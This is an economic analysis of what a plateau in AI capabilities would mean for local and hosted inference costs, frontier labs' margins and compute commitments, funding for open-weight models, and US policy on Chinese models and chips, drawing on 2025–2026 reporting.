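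Users can also combine local and data-centre models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day with 80.2 million queries, sending easy ones to four small models on Apple computers and the rest to a large model in a data centre. With a router that chose the right model 80% of the time, this cost 59% less than sending everything to the large model. Most of the saving came from using smaller models, so a company could get much of it by hosting small models on its own servers.

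### How good are models that run on personal hardware?

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 models that use at most 20 billion weights per token. Of their roughly one million queries, half were real chat messages, almost half were reasoning problems, and the rest were standard test questions. The best single local model from 2023 answered 23.2% of the queries successfully, the best from 2024 answered 48.7%, and the best from 2025, gpt-oss-120b, answered 71.3%.

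The study's headline figure of 88.7% is less realistic because it counts a query as answered if any of the models got it right, which assumes the user always knows which one to ask. The chat results are also generous, because a local model succeeded if an AI judge rated its answer at least as good as that of Qwen3-235B, an open model. Every query was a single question with a single answer. The revised version of the study still relies mainly on models from October 2025 and earlier, so it doesn't show how today's local models compare with today's frontier models.

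In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models able to run on one top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, performed as well as the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier. LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, for example, scored 74% on a set of graduate-level science questions in July 2025, one point below OpenAI's o1 from the previous December. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models than large ones for particular benchmarks, so the gap with the best models may be longer in everyday use. As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's list of work on open models included no newer estimate.

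Mozilla's September 2026 figures suggest that how good an open model someone can run still depends heavily on their hardware. The best open model was three points behind the best closed one on the Artificial Analysis index. The gap was ten points for the best open model that fits on a single server and 23 points for the best that fits on a single graphics processor. If frontier models stopped improving, the single-processor models would have the most catching up to do, and they might be too small to close the gap completely.

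### Memory and graphics cards in 2026

The hardware has become much more expensive, largely because AI data centres compete for the same memory chips. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that revenue from DRAM, the working memory of computers, rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 while shipments rose only about 4%. The average price must therefore have risen about 4.5-fold. Laptop memory cost nearly six times as much as before the shortage, according to TechRadar's *This is no longer just about RAM and SSDs*.

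Graphics card prices rose next, and in November they were 35% higher than three months earlier, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026). The cheapest RTX 5050, an entry-level card, went from $310 to $420 in the United States in a single month. In China, one version of the much faster RTX 5080 had already risen from $1,477 to $1,773 in July, according to TechSpot's *Graphics card prices jump by up to 20% in China* (2026). The RTX 5090 is in short supply, so the price of under $2,500 that Epoch AI gave in 2025 is probably out of date. A 35% increase would raise the price of the card in the worked example to $2,700, and the total cost at 10% use from $3.80 to about $5.04 per million tokens.

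Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports a forecast that DRAM contract prices will rise another 10–15% in the fourth quarter. The research firm TrendForce expects the increases to shrink in 2027, from 5–10% in the first quarter to 0–5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). If its quarterly forecasts hold, prices will be 8% to 31% higher at the end of 2027 than a year earlier.

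Hosting companies also face high memory prices. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory and flash storage will take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. But a shared server spreads the cost of its memory over many more tokens than a home computer does, so expensive memory makes owning hardware even less attractive compared with renting.

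### Image generators

Image generators need far less memory. Black Forest Labs' compressed model fits on an 8 GB card, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 is even smaller. Image generators refine the whole picture at once over a series of steps, so their speed depends more on the card's computing power than on its memory bandwidth.

If the card in the worked example made a picture in 10 seconds, a thousand pictures would use about 17 cents of electricity. Even if the card were in use just 10% of the time, its cost would add about $2.11, or a fifth of a cent per picture. Most users of image generators would therefore gain little from renting, which may be another reason why old models have survived so well outside their developers' control.

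### Open and closed prices

Open models have a reputation for being cheap, and list prices support it. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, according to SemiAnalysis. Mozilla found in September that the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed model. An open model two points behind Claude Fable 5 cost 30% as much.

Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Village, which sells data software, took 201 budgets for a single task, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1% to 300% of what the task costs with GPT-5. It then found the most capable model within each budget. That model was open-weight at 41% of budgets at the end of June and at 3% by 31 October.

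The two results are compatible, partly because they compare different things. An open model can cost much less than a closed flagship and still lose to a cheaper closed model from the flagship's maker. Village credits most of the change to two such models from OpenAI, GPT-6 Luna in September and GPT-6.1 Terra in October, along with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Mozilla's prices predate both OpenAI releases.

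List prices also leave out how many tokens a model uses per task. A model that costs $15 per million tokens and uses 40,000 tokens on a task costs 60 cents for that task. One that costs $25 per million but uses only 20,000 tokens costs 50 cents. Village measures cost per task, which is closer to what customers care about, but its costs and capability scores are both estimates.

Independent evidence supports the direction of Village's finding better than the exact figure. The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reports that conference speakers credited cheaper releases from OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as open models, with helping businesses control spending. Mozilla records that DeepSeek raised its output prices 2.3- to 4.6-fold on 16 August, the first such increase by an open developer. DeepSeek V4 Flash had been the best buy at nearly a third of Village's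 budgets in June, so the price rise may explain part of the fall.

The 3% is also unusually low in a series that varies widely. From the start of 2024 to September 2026, the open share at the end of each quarter ranged from 6% to 52% and averaged about 26%. It usually jumped when a strong, cheap open model came out, then fell by about half or more by the next quarter. The result depends on the range of budgets too. If Village includes budgets from 0.3% to ten times GPT-5's cost, the October share rises to 16%, because tiny open models win at the lowest budgets.

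This measure ignores models that come a close second, so a 3% share doesn't mean that open models are poor value. Village also uses only the prices of online services, which leaves out people who run models on hardware they already own. But for someone choosing a service in late 2026 purely on price and ability, the best choice was usually a closed model.

### Which costs would keep falling?

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that it fell 5- to 10-fold a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and attributes this to economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that it fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Mozilla found that the price of the cheapest model at GPT-4's level fell about 60-fold in 45 months,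 or roughly threefold a year. The decline has been faster for recent models. According to Village, a task that cost 79 cents with GPT-5 at its launch cost about 2 cents with a newer model by October 2026.

Much of the drop in running costs comes from replacing one model with another, which would end if nobody released new ones. Willison reports Alibaba's claim that Qwen3.6-27B beats its previous open flagship on all major coding benchmarks. The older model takes up 807 GB and the newer one 55.6 GB, so the memory requirement fell by a factor of 14.5. The newer model isn't necessarily faster, though, because it is dense and reads all 27 billion weights for each token, while the older one reads only 17 billion.

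If the frontier stalled but developers kept publishing open models, the cost of running a model with a given level of ability could keep falling for some time as small models approached the level of large ones. If new releases stopped, further savings would have to come from better hardware and software for running the weights users already had.

Hardware has improved more slowly than models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. Better models accounted for a 3.1-fold gain and better hardware for 1.7-fold. Hardware improved accuracy per unit of energy by more, 5.9-fold, because newer chips also finish sooner. But the card they used to represent 2023, the Quadro RTX 6000, has a datasheet dated March 2019, and the Apple chip they used for 2025 came out in 2024. Over the five and a half years between the two, even the 5.9-fold gain is less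 than 40% a year.

Software improvements for existing models would add to that. Gains like the 36% from speculative decoding and the 42% from better Apple software need no new weights, although speculative decoding works best for models whose developers prepared them for it. Competition could also bring hosted prices closer to the cost of running the servers, but that would be a one-time saving because it comes out of the profit margin. Quantisation is mostly a one-time saving too, since many users already run models at 4 bits.

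If hardware and software improvements together let the same weights produce 1.4 times as many tokens per dollar each year, a tenfold fall in cost would take almost seven years. At the rates in *The Price of Progress*, it takes 12 to 17 months.

Memory prices could raise or lower that estimate. If AI investment collapsed, data centres would buy fewer chips, and memory and second-hand hardware would probably become much cheaper. If models stopped improving for technical reasons while more people used them, demand for memory could stay high, and running an old model at home could remain expensive for years.

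## What would a plateau do to the companies at the frontier?

A plateau would let the leading AI companies sell each model for longer, but it would also give cheaper rivals time to match that model. Whether profits rose or fell would depend on which effect was stronger.

Suppose a model costs D to develop and earns revenue of R a month for T months. It breaks even at

gross margin = D / (R × T)

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying for inference. With D at $2 billion and R at $1 billion, a model that sells for four months needs a gross margin of 50%, and one that sells for 24 months needs about 8%.

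A plateau therefore lowers the margin a company needs. If inference costs $500 million a month and usage stays constant, a company with 24 months to recover its $2 billion has to earn $83 million a month above that cost, so it could charge 42% less than a company with only four months. But competition also limits the margin a company can charge, and price cuts reduce revenue unless customers respond by using the model more.

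### Do today's models earn back their cost?

GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for only about four months, from August to December 2025. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI had about $6 billion in revenue in that time and spent about $4 billion on inference, a gross margin of around 30%. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. To earn that back in four months, it would have needed a gross margin of 83%, compared with 14% over 24 months at the same rate of sales.

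The estimate is rough because the revenue includes everything OpenAI sold, and there is no clear way to decide how much research to attribute to a single model. Staff, marketing and administration also used up almost all of the $2 billion gross profit. If those costs had continued, extra months of sales would have contributed very little towards research. Sevilla and colleagues consider gross margin a better guide to long-run profits because marketing costs usually grow more slowly than revenue, but that assumes revenue keeps growing, which a plateau could prevent.

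Anthropic's margins are much higher than OpenAI's. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), which is a gross margin of 85%. The margins differ partly because OpenAI spent 40% to 50% of its inference budget on free users, while about 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from business customers who paid by usage.

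Anthropic also spent $9.7 billion on computing for research in those six months. If that is D, and R is the $5.7 billion a month Anthropic earned in the third quarter, a model that sells for six months needs a gross margin of 29% to break even. The calculation leaves out researchers' salaries, but Anthropic appears to recover the computing cost of its models comfortably even without a plateau.

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, on revenue of $17 billion, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. The company mainly blamed $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that convert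 into Anthropic shares.

### How far could prices fall?

Once a company has developed a model, it is better off selling at any price above the cost of inference than not selling. A price war could therefore continue long after prices became too low to recover D.

In *Unit economics vs. the singularity*, thomaaaskirk argues that a plateau could start such a war. Companies that sell ordinary business software earn high margins partly because customers find it hard to switch, but a programmer can often switch AI models by changing one setting. Distillation also helps rivals catch up cheaply. When the rival models are good enough, prices fall towards the cost of inference. thomaaaskirk suggests that Anthropic's profit margin might end up closer to Walmart's 3% than to Microsoft's 43%.

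Open weights make this more likely because a company that hosts someone else's model has a D of zero, although it still has to pay for inference, as Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* points out. Such a host needs only enough margin to cover staff and other overheads. Open weights can therefore cap the prices of closed models even if most customers never run a model themselves, as Dubach notes in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*.

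Investors had expected the high cost of frontier models to keep competitors out. The Vox article *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026) argues that this barrier is weaker than they thought, because within two months three Chinese companies released much cheaper models that were close to the American frontier. Axios reported that companies were already switching from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones before Kimi K3 came out in July. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released cheaper models, which protect their sales but at lower prices.

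If the frontier stopped advancing, the gap formula suggests that open-weight models would close most of the distance within six months to a year. Other closed models might catch up sooner. Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook GPT-5's base model within three months.

How fast the price falls matters as much as how far it falls. The table below continues the example of a model that cost $2 billion, starts with revenue of $1 billion a month and costs $500 million a month to run. It assumes that usage and running costs stay constant and that the company stops selling once the price no longer covers those running costs.

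| Fall in price each month | Months sold above running cost | Total gross profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | $7.8 billion |
| 5% | 14 | $3.2 billion |
| 8% | 9 | $2.1 billion |
| 10% | 7 | $1.7 billion |
| 15% | 5 | $1.2 billion |

The model earns back its cost only if the price falls by no more than about 8% a month. *The Price of Progress* reports 5- to 10-fold annual declines, or 13% to 17% a month. But much of that decline came from new models that were cheaper to run, and fewer of those would appear during a plateau. Lower running costs would also help the seller, so the table is probably too pessimistic.

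Companies that start with a high margin have much more time before falling prices reach their running costs. With Anthropic's 85% margin, this would take more than a year if prices fell fivefold a year. Over that time, Anthropic would earn gross profit equal to 4.7 months of its starting revenue, or about $26 billion at the third-quarter rate. That is 2.7 times what it spent on research computing in the first half of the year.

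OpenAI would have had much less room to absorb falling prices in 2025. If GPT-5 had stayed on sale but its price had fallen by 5% a month, it would have earned about $2.1 billion in gross profit before the price reached running costs, less than half of the $5 billion spent on research. Anthropic could therefore gain from a plateau on its existing models, while a company with GPT-5's margins could lose even if prices fell slowly. Both companies' profits would shrink once rivals caught up, unless customers had a reason other than intelligence to pay more.

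### Would customers still pay more?

In an essay for Interconnects, Lambert argues that if models reached a ceiling in useful intelligence, closed labs would compete by making their models faster or more efficient. Customers buy a whole system, which includes the model, the software that lets it use tools, and the computers that run it. A company that controls all of these can make them work well together, whereas the developer of an open model has to make it work in many different settings. Lambert compares choosing a closed model to paying more for an iPhone to avoid the small annoyances of a cheaper phone.

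The premium could be small. In the example with a 24-month life, the company recovers its costs if it charges 17% more than it spends on inference. People who use AI for hours every day might well pay that much for a faster or more reliable product. Lambert would pay $2,000 a month for today's coding tools.

Anthropic's sales give some support to this view. Customers can leave easily, but so far most have stayed and bought more. In September, the customers it had a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much, a net revenue retention of about 900%. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That was only about 3.5% of third-quarter revenue.

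But these customers were also getting better models. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, and *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) describes the company as racing against churn, the loss of existing customers. The figure shows that Anthropic has hardly any experience of selling old models. It doesn't show how many customers would have left without new ones, because many probably just moved from one Claude model to the next.

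The integration argument also holds only if customers can't combine one company's tools with another's model. Dubach ran Kimi K3 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If that combination works well enough, Anthropic could have the best tool and still lose the revenue from running the model, which provides most of its income. Lambert also accepts that improving models at a fixed level of intelligence could lower the margin on selling that intelligence.

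A small number of sellers might keep prices up without any such advantage. Hobart (2026), in *Understanding Anthropic*, expects AI to support several large companies because it needs so much capital, as in cloud computing, where three companies each have more than a tenth of the market. Sevilla and colleagues add that companies often make high profits in markets with few sellers. This argument is more convincing for cloud computing, which requires building data centres, than for AI, where a competitor can download an open-weight model and rent the hardware to run it.

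Companies could also stop selling access to their best models and use them to run their own software businesses, a future Semafor describes. Keeping the models private would prevent distillation. In a plateau, this strategy would work only until open models caught up. After that, the labs' software businesses would face competitors with equally good AI. Another option for OpenAI is advertising, which Sevilla and colleagues estimate could bring in $2 billion to $15 billion a year without any growth in the number of ChatGPT users. Many of those users may care more about a familiar product than about which model it runs on.

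Frontier companies will probably keep some price premium because customers have built their models into existing systems and are used to them. That premium could be enough to pay for a model that sells for two years, but it is much less likely to preserve an 85% gross margin.

### Why a sudden plateau would be worse

Frontier companies pay for the next model before they know how good it will be. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* discusses an argument by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a company can lose more money every year even though each of its models is profitable. In Amodei's simplified example, each model earns twice its training cost, but the company is already paying for a much more expensive successor.

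Suppose each model costs five times as much as the one before and earns twice its cost in the following year, after inference:

| Year | Spent on a new model | Earned from the previous model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | $0 | −$1 billion |
| 2 | $5 billion | $2 billion | −$3 billion |
| 3 | $25 billion | $10 billion | −$15 billion |
| 4 | $0 | $50 billion | +$50 billion |

If the third model succeeds and the company then stops, it finishes $31 billion ahead. If the third model is no better than the second, the company might earn only another $10 billion in year 4 and finish $9 billion behind. If it had seen the plateau coming, it would have saved the $25 billion it spent on the third model, kept selling the second and finished $16 billion ahead.

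*AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* makes a similar case to Amodei's, arguing that labs already make money on serving customers and that most of their spending is on future capacity. But this is reassuring only if the companies can stop spending when they need to, and Anthropic has already made commitments of about $895.4 billion. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) gives the schedule, which works out as follows:

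| Period | Payments due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $70 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $447.9 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. If the company had no other costs, that would just about cover the first year's payments, but it would need about 70% more revenue to cover the payments that follow. Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates that annualised revenue had grown to $80 billion by the end of October.

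Some of Anthropic's contracts are "take or pay", which means it has to pay for computing power even if it doesn't use it. But many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and in June Anthropic had contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future sales.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the commitments are more flexible, because Anthropic can end the agreements or because they start only if certain conditions are met. But the $895.4 billion total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion for computing agreements without a fixed price.

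Anthropic would have time to respond even if the plateau came suddenly. In September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate, scheduled payments would exceed revenue by a total of about $159 billion by the end of 2030, slightly more than those reserves. If price competition cut revenue in half, the reserves would run out in early 2029. Salaries and other costs would use up the money sooner in both cases, while the proceeds of the November share sale and any cancelled agreements would make it last longer. Suppliers might also accept lower payments to keep Anthropic from going bankrupt.

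A plateau would be much easier to manage if Anthropic expected it. The company could stop signing long agreements, let flexible ones lapse and rent for shorter periods. At present it is doing the opposite, replacing short-term computing power with multi-year contracts, because short-term capacity costs much more and was the main cause of the third-quarter loss. The longer contracts will lower costs as long as demand grows, but will leave Anthropic with more unused capacity if demand stops growing.

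Anthropic's strategy also assumes continued progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes the core of its business plan as using AI to improve AI, and notes the company's own warning that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve this. Even if progress seemed to have stopped, few companies would be confident enough to give up research. The flat period after GPT-4 ended with OpenAI's first reasoning models, and a company that had given up research would have been badly placed to compete with them. Some of the savings a plateau offers in theory would therefore not appear for years.

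OpenAI looks more exposed than Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, it had revenue of nearly $7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion, up from $9.3 billion, according to *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter* (The Next Web). It has also signed large computing deals based on expected revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Google, which earns most of its money elsewhere, could wait much longer for AI to pay off. A plateau would also hurt suppliers. Nvidia and Oracle depend on OpenAI keeping its commitments, and Anthropic's largest suppliers include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which compete with it in AI.

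### What would a crash leave behind?

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed. Many went bankrupt, and later owners used their cables to provide cheap internet connections. If AI companies also overbuilt and went bankrupt, they might leave behind many cheap data centres.

A crash could make data centres much cheaper to own. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. With the building cost spread over five years, the total is $8.5 billion a year. Someone who bought the same data centre after a crash for a tenth of its original price would pay about $1.7 billion a year, or 80% less.

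Power costs are therefore a fairly weak objection. Running one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $600 million at an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is only about 7% of the original annual cost, so a new owner could cover it while charging much less than the first owner needed to.

The short life of chips is a bigger problem. A fibre-optic cable can last for decades, and its owner can increase its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. Servers account for 60% of a data centre's total cost of ownership, and they wear out. Newer chips also eventually do the same work so cheaply that the old ones aren't worth the electricity they use.

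How soon that happens depends on how fast chips improve. Suppose that each year's new data centres do 40% more work for the same total cost, slightly faster than the gain in energy efficiency implied by Saad-Falcon and colleagues' figures. After five years, a new facility could do the same work as the old gigawatt facility for about $1.6 billion a year. The old one would still be cheaper, at $0.9 billion a year, if its owner had paid almost nothing for it. The new facility would become cheaper after about seven years, or after just over three if the work done for the same cost doubled each year. These figures assume that the old chips still work, but heavy use could cause many to fail earlier.

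A crash would therefore probably leave several years of cheap computing, compared with decades of cheap fibre. The buildings, cooling systems and grid connections would last longer, but filling them with new chips would require more investment. Some planned data centres would also never be built, since half of Anthropic's commitments fall after 2030 and suppliers would be unlikely to build for a customer that could no longer pay.

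Cheap computing would help anyone who wanted to run an open-weight model, especially a very large one such as Kimi K3, but it would hurt a frontier company that had survived the crash and was still bound by its old contracts. If that company paid $8.5 billion a year for each gigawatt and a rival host paid $1.7 billion, the rival could profit at prices that didn't cover the frontier company's inference costs.

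## Who would pay for new open-weight models?

A company that hosts someone else's open-weight model can charge less than the frontier companies because it has no development costs to recover. The model's developer still has to cover those costs. Since anyone can download the weights for free, the developer has to earn the money from something other than selling the weights, or find a backer who doesn't need to be repaid.

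### Selling chips and cloud services

Nvidia earns money when people run AI models on its chips, whoever made the models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October. At an assumed gross margin of 70%, Nvidia would recover that sum from about $1.1 billion of additional chip sales. Nvidia reported revenue of $57 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2025, so $1.1 billion is less than two days of revenue at that rate.

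The policy also depended on Jensen Huang, who had run Nvidia for 33 years and lobbied against restrictions on Chinese open models. He resigned on 12 November 2026. Nvidia expects its product plans and customer commitments to continue without interruption, but its announcement does not mention open models. Nvidia had four deals with AI start-ups under discussion, including a partnership with Reflection AI and the $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, writes that Nvidia paid for Hugging Face in September, so the companies had probably agreed the purchase by then but not completed it.

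One industry figure told the Financial Times that losing Huang would slow open models but not end them. That seems about right. Any Nvidia chief executive would want cheap models that increase demand for chips, but Huang's successor may be less willing to pay for those models.

Amazon has a similar motive. On 1 December it released Ergo, its first open-weight language model, which has 1.1 trillion weights. Amazon (2026) says it did this because customers want control over their AI, including the freedom to run it on their own hardware. Amazon also rents out Ergo through its Bedrock service for $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, according to TrustList's *Ergo launch*. Moonshot charges $3 and $15 for Kimi K3.

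The fastest version of Ergo runs only on Amazon's own Trainium chips. It generates 2,200 tokens a second, compared with just over 400 for the standard service, as Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*. The free weights therefore help advertise a paid service whose speed other hosts would struggle to match.

Ergo, the model Amazon is giving away, is not a frontier model, though. On Amazon's private software-engineering tests, it scored 65.4, compared with 85.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On the longest tasks, Ergo scored 20.5, compared with 72.6 for Claude Fable 5.2.

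During a plateau, chip and cloud companies would have a strong reason to support open models but a weaker reason to pay for new ones. If companies stopped building ever larger training clusters, Nvidia and Amazon would depend more on customers who run models, and good free models create such customers. But existing free models would do that too, so a new one that scored no higher would lead to few extra chip sales unless it was cheaper to run or designed for a new generation of hardware.

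### Winning users and researchers

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) have no chip business to support their models. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), developers like these earn money mainly by adapting models for particular customers, hosting them, and selling agents that carry out tasks inside a company. A free release brings in people who might later pay for one of these services.

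Openness can also attract staff. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business publication 36Kr in 2024 that openness is more a matter of culture than of business, that the company loses little by publishing its work, and that researchers find it rewarding when others follow their ideas. That reward may matter a good deal to DeepSeek, which pays its staff about half as much as OpenAI or Anthropic does.

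Demand for open models is growing. Gillin reports that their share of the tokens passing through Vercel's gateway rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. But much of the money goes to other hosts. The time a developer needs to recover its costs is

months = D / (V × f × m)

where D is the development cost, V is what all users together pay to use the model each month, f is the share of that spending that goes to the developer's own service, and m is the gross margin. Suppose that D is $100 million, V is $50 million, f is 40% and m is 25%. The developer earns $5 million a month and needs 20 months. If it replaces the model after six months, it has recovered only $30 million.

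In this example, if a plateau let the developer sell the model for two years, it would make a small profit instead of a loss. But if competition between hosts halved the margin, the developer would need 40 months to break even.

The same calculation shows why a developer might stop publishing. If it kept the weights private and lost no customers, f would be 100% and it would need only eight months. It would gain from closing the model unless customers' spending on it fell by more than 60%. A developer whose model is clearly behind would probably lose most of its customers if it closed, because they came for the price and the freedom to switch hosts. A developer that has caught up has more to sell, but if the frontier stalled, several would catch up at about the same time, and customers who disliked the closed model would have plenty of alternatives.

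Publicity would probably suffer most. Users and investors take an interest in a new model because it is better than the last one, and engagement with a release already lasts only about six weeks on average. A plateau would make fundraising harder for a start-up that relies on each release to raise its next round. Overall, a plateau would help developers that already have paying customers and hurt those that still depend on investors.

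### Governments and non-profits

The Trump administration wants the world to build on American open models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross argued for this in August, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that more American open-source AI was key to competing with China, as Revell (2026) reports in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*.

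Governments have provided some money for training open models. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded the non-profit Ai2 a combined $152 million to build fully open models, about half from each. That is less than a third of the roughly $500 million a single frontier training run costs.

A budget of that size falls further behind with every generation while the frontier advances, but it would eventually be enough to match the frontier if progress stopped. Suppose that better methods and chips cut the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability threefold a year. A $500 million training run would then cost $152 million after about 13 months. If costs fell only 1.5-fold a year, which is more likely if researchers have run out of good ideas, it would take about three years. Experiments and salaries would add to the cost, but a public project willing to wait longer could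 still afford to match the frontier.

A plateau would strengthen the public motive most. Non-profits don't need to recover their costs, and a government that wants its country's models used in foreign schools and offices would benefit for longer from each model. The main danger is that a crash would shrink public budgets too, and some of the funding is private, since a chip company provided half of Ai2's award.

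### Signs of closing

In April 2026 Meta, once the leading publisher of open models, launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights. On 15 October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a downloadable version with 816 billion weights. But Meta is keeping its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed for security and performance reasons, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

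Alibaba similarly publishes many Qwen models, but it released its largest model of September 2025, Qwen3-Max, only through its own services. If other companies follow this pattern, new open-weight models will keep appearing, but companies will keep their best models private. How far open-weight models lag behind private ones will then depend partly on what companies choose to hold back.

Licences are also getting tighter. Meta's new licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers, but not all, use Muse Spark Open for free. Amazon wrote its own licence for Ergo, and Zhipu and Alibaba have set or proposed extra conditions for large users. Such terms may even help new releases continue, because developers have more reason to publish models if they can charge their biggest users.

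Meta's return and Amazon's arrival, both within the past two months, are better evidence about the near future than Meta's decision in April. They also show how quickly a company can change its mind. Muse Spark Open scored 28.1 on Amazon's private tests, less than half of Ergo's score, so Meta's return has done little to advance the capabilities of the best open-weight models.

### Why Washington stopped short of a ban

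In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, recalled that Washington had been debating a ban on open-weight models a year earlier. He wanted the United States to export them instead, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

The debate returned in July 2026, the month of Kimi K3's release. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, instead of a ban, officials were considering writing procurement rules, pressing American companies to drop Chinese models, or threatening to put the developers on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to listed organisations. Bessent also threatened the developers with sanctions, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026).

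By 24 July the administration was defending open-weight models in general but accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable through distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Zhou found that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation.

This left open the possibility of restricting Chinese models later. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred to ban specific models. The industry had lobbied hard against wider restrictions. A letter published by Microsoft (2026) argued that American leadership depended on a strong open ecosystem, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later signed an open letter against regulating open weights. The Decoder notes that most of the companies behind the second letter have business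 interests in open models.

Brookings makes a more general argument, comparing a ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices at home, slowed innovation and left foreign markets to China. The comparison may understate the problem, because customs officers can stop cars at a port but not files that people have already copied.

Safety testing could also affect American releases. A presidential order in June set up voluntary government testing of frontier models before release. Officials first told companies that it would not apply to American open-weight models, then reportedly prepared to include those that reached frontier level, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026). The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, as CBS News' *White House framework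 for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), senators complain that such unpredictable policy gives buyers more reason to choose Chinese open models.

Congress is considering narrower restrictions. The proposed China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese AI models, or software that relies on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would apply to the Defense Department and also cover "derivative models", including those made by further training, distilling, compressing or merging a restricted model.

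That definition would cover many models, since 70% of new derivatives in February 2026 were based on a Chinese model. American software companies that sell to the government would need to rebuild their products on models such as Ergo or Beam. The restrictions would therefore reduce demand for Chinese models but create paying customers for American ones.

### Chips and distillation

Chinese developers could also lose the computing power they need to make new models. Many have avoided the limits on importing Nvidia chips into China by using them in overseas data centres. Since 19 November 2026 a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

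Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That implies it now releases a major model about every six months. If the frontier kept gaining 1.1 ECI points a month and each new Moonshot model were as close to the frontier at release as before, a one-year interval would widen Moonshot's average gap by 3.3 points and its gap just before each release by 6.6 points.

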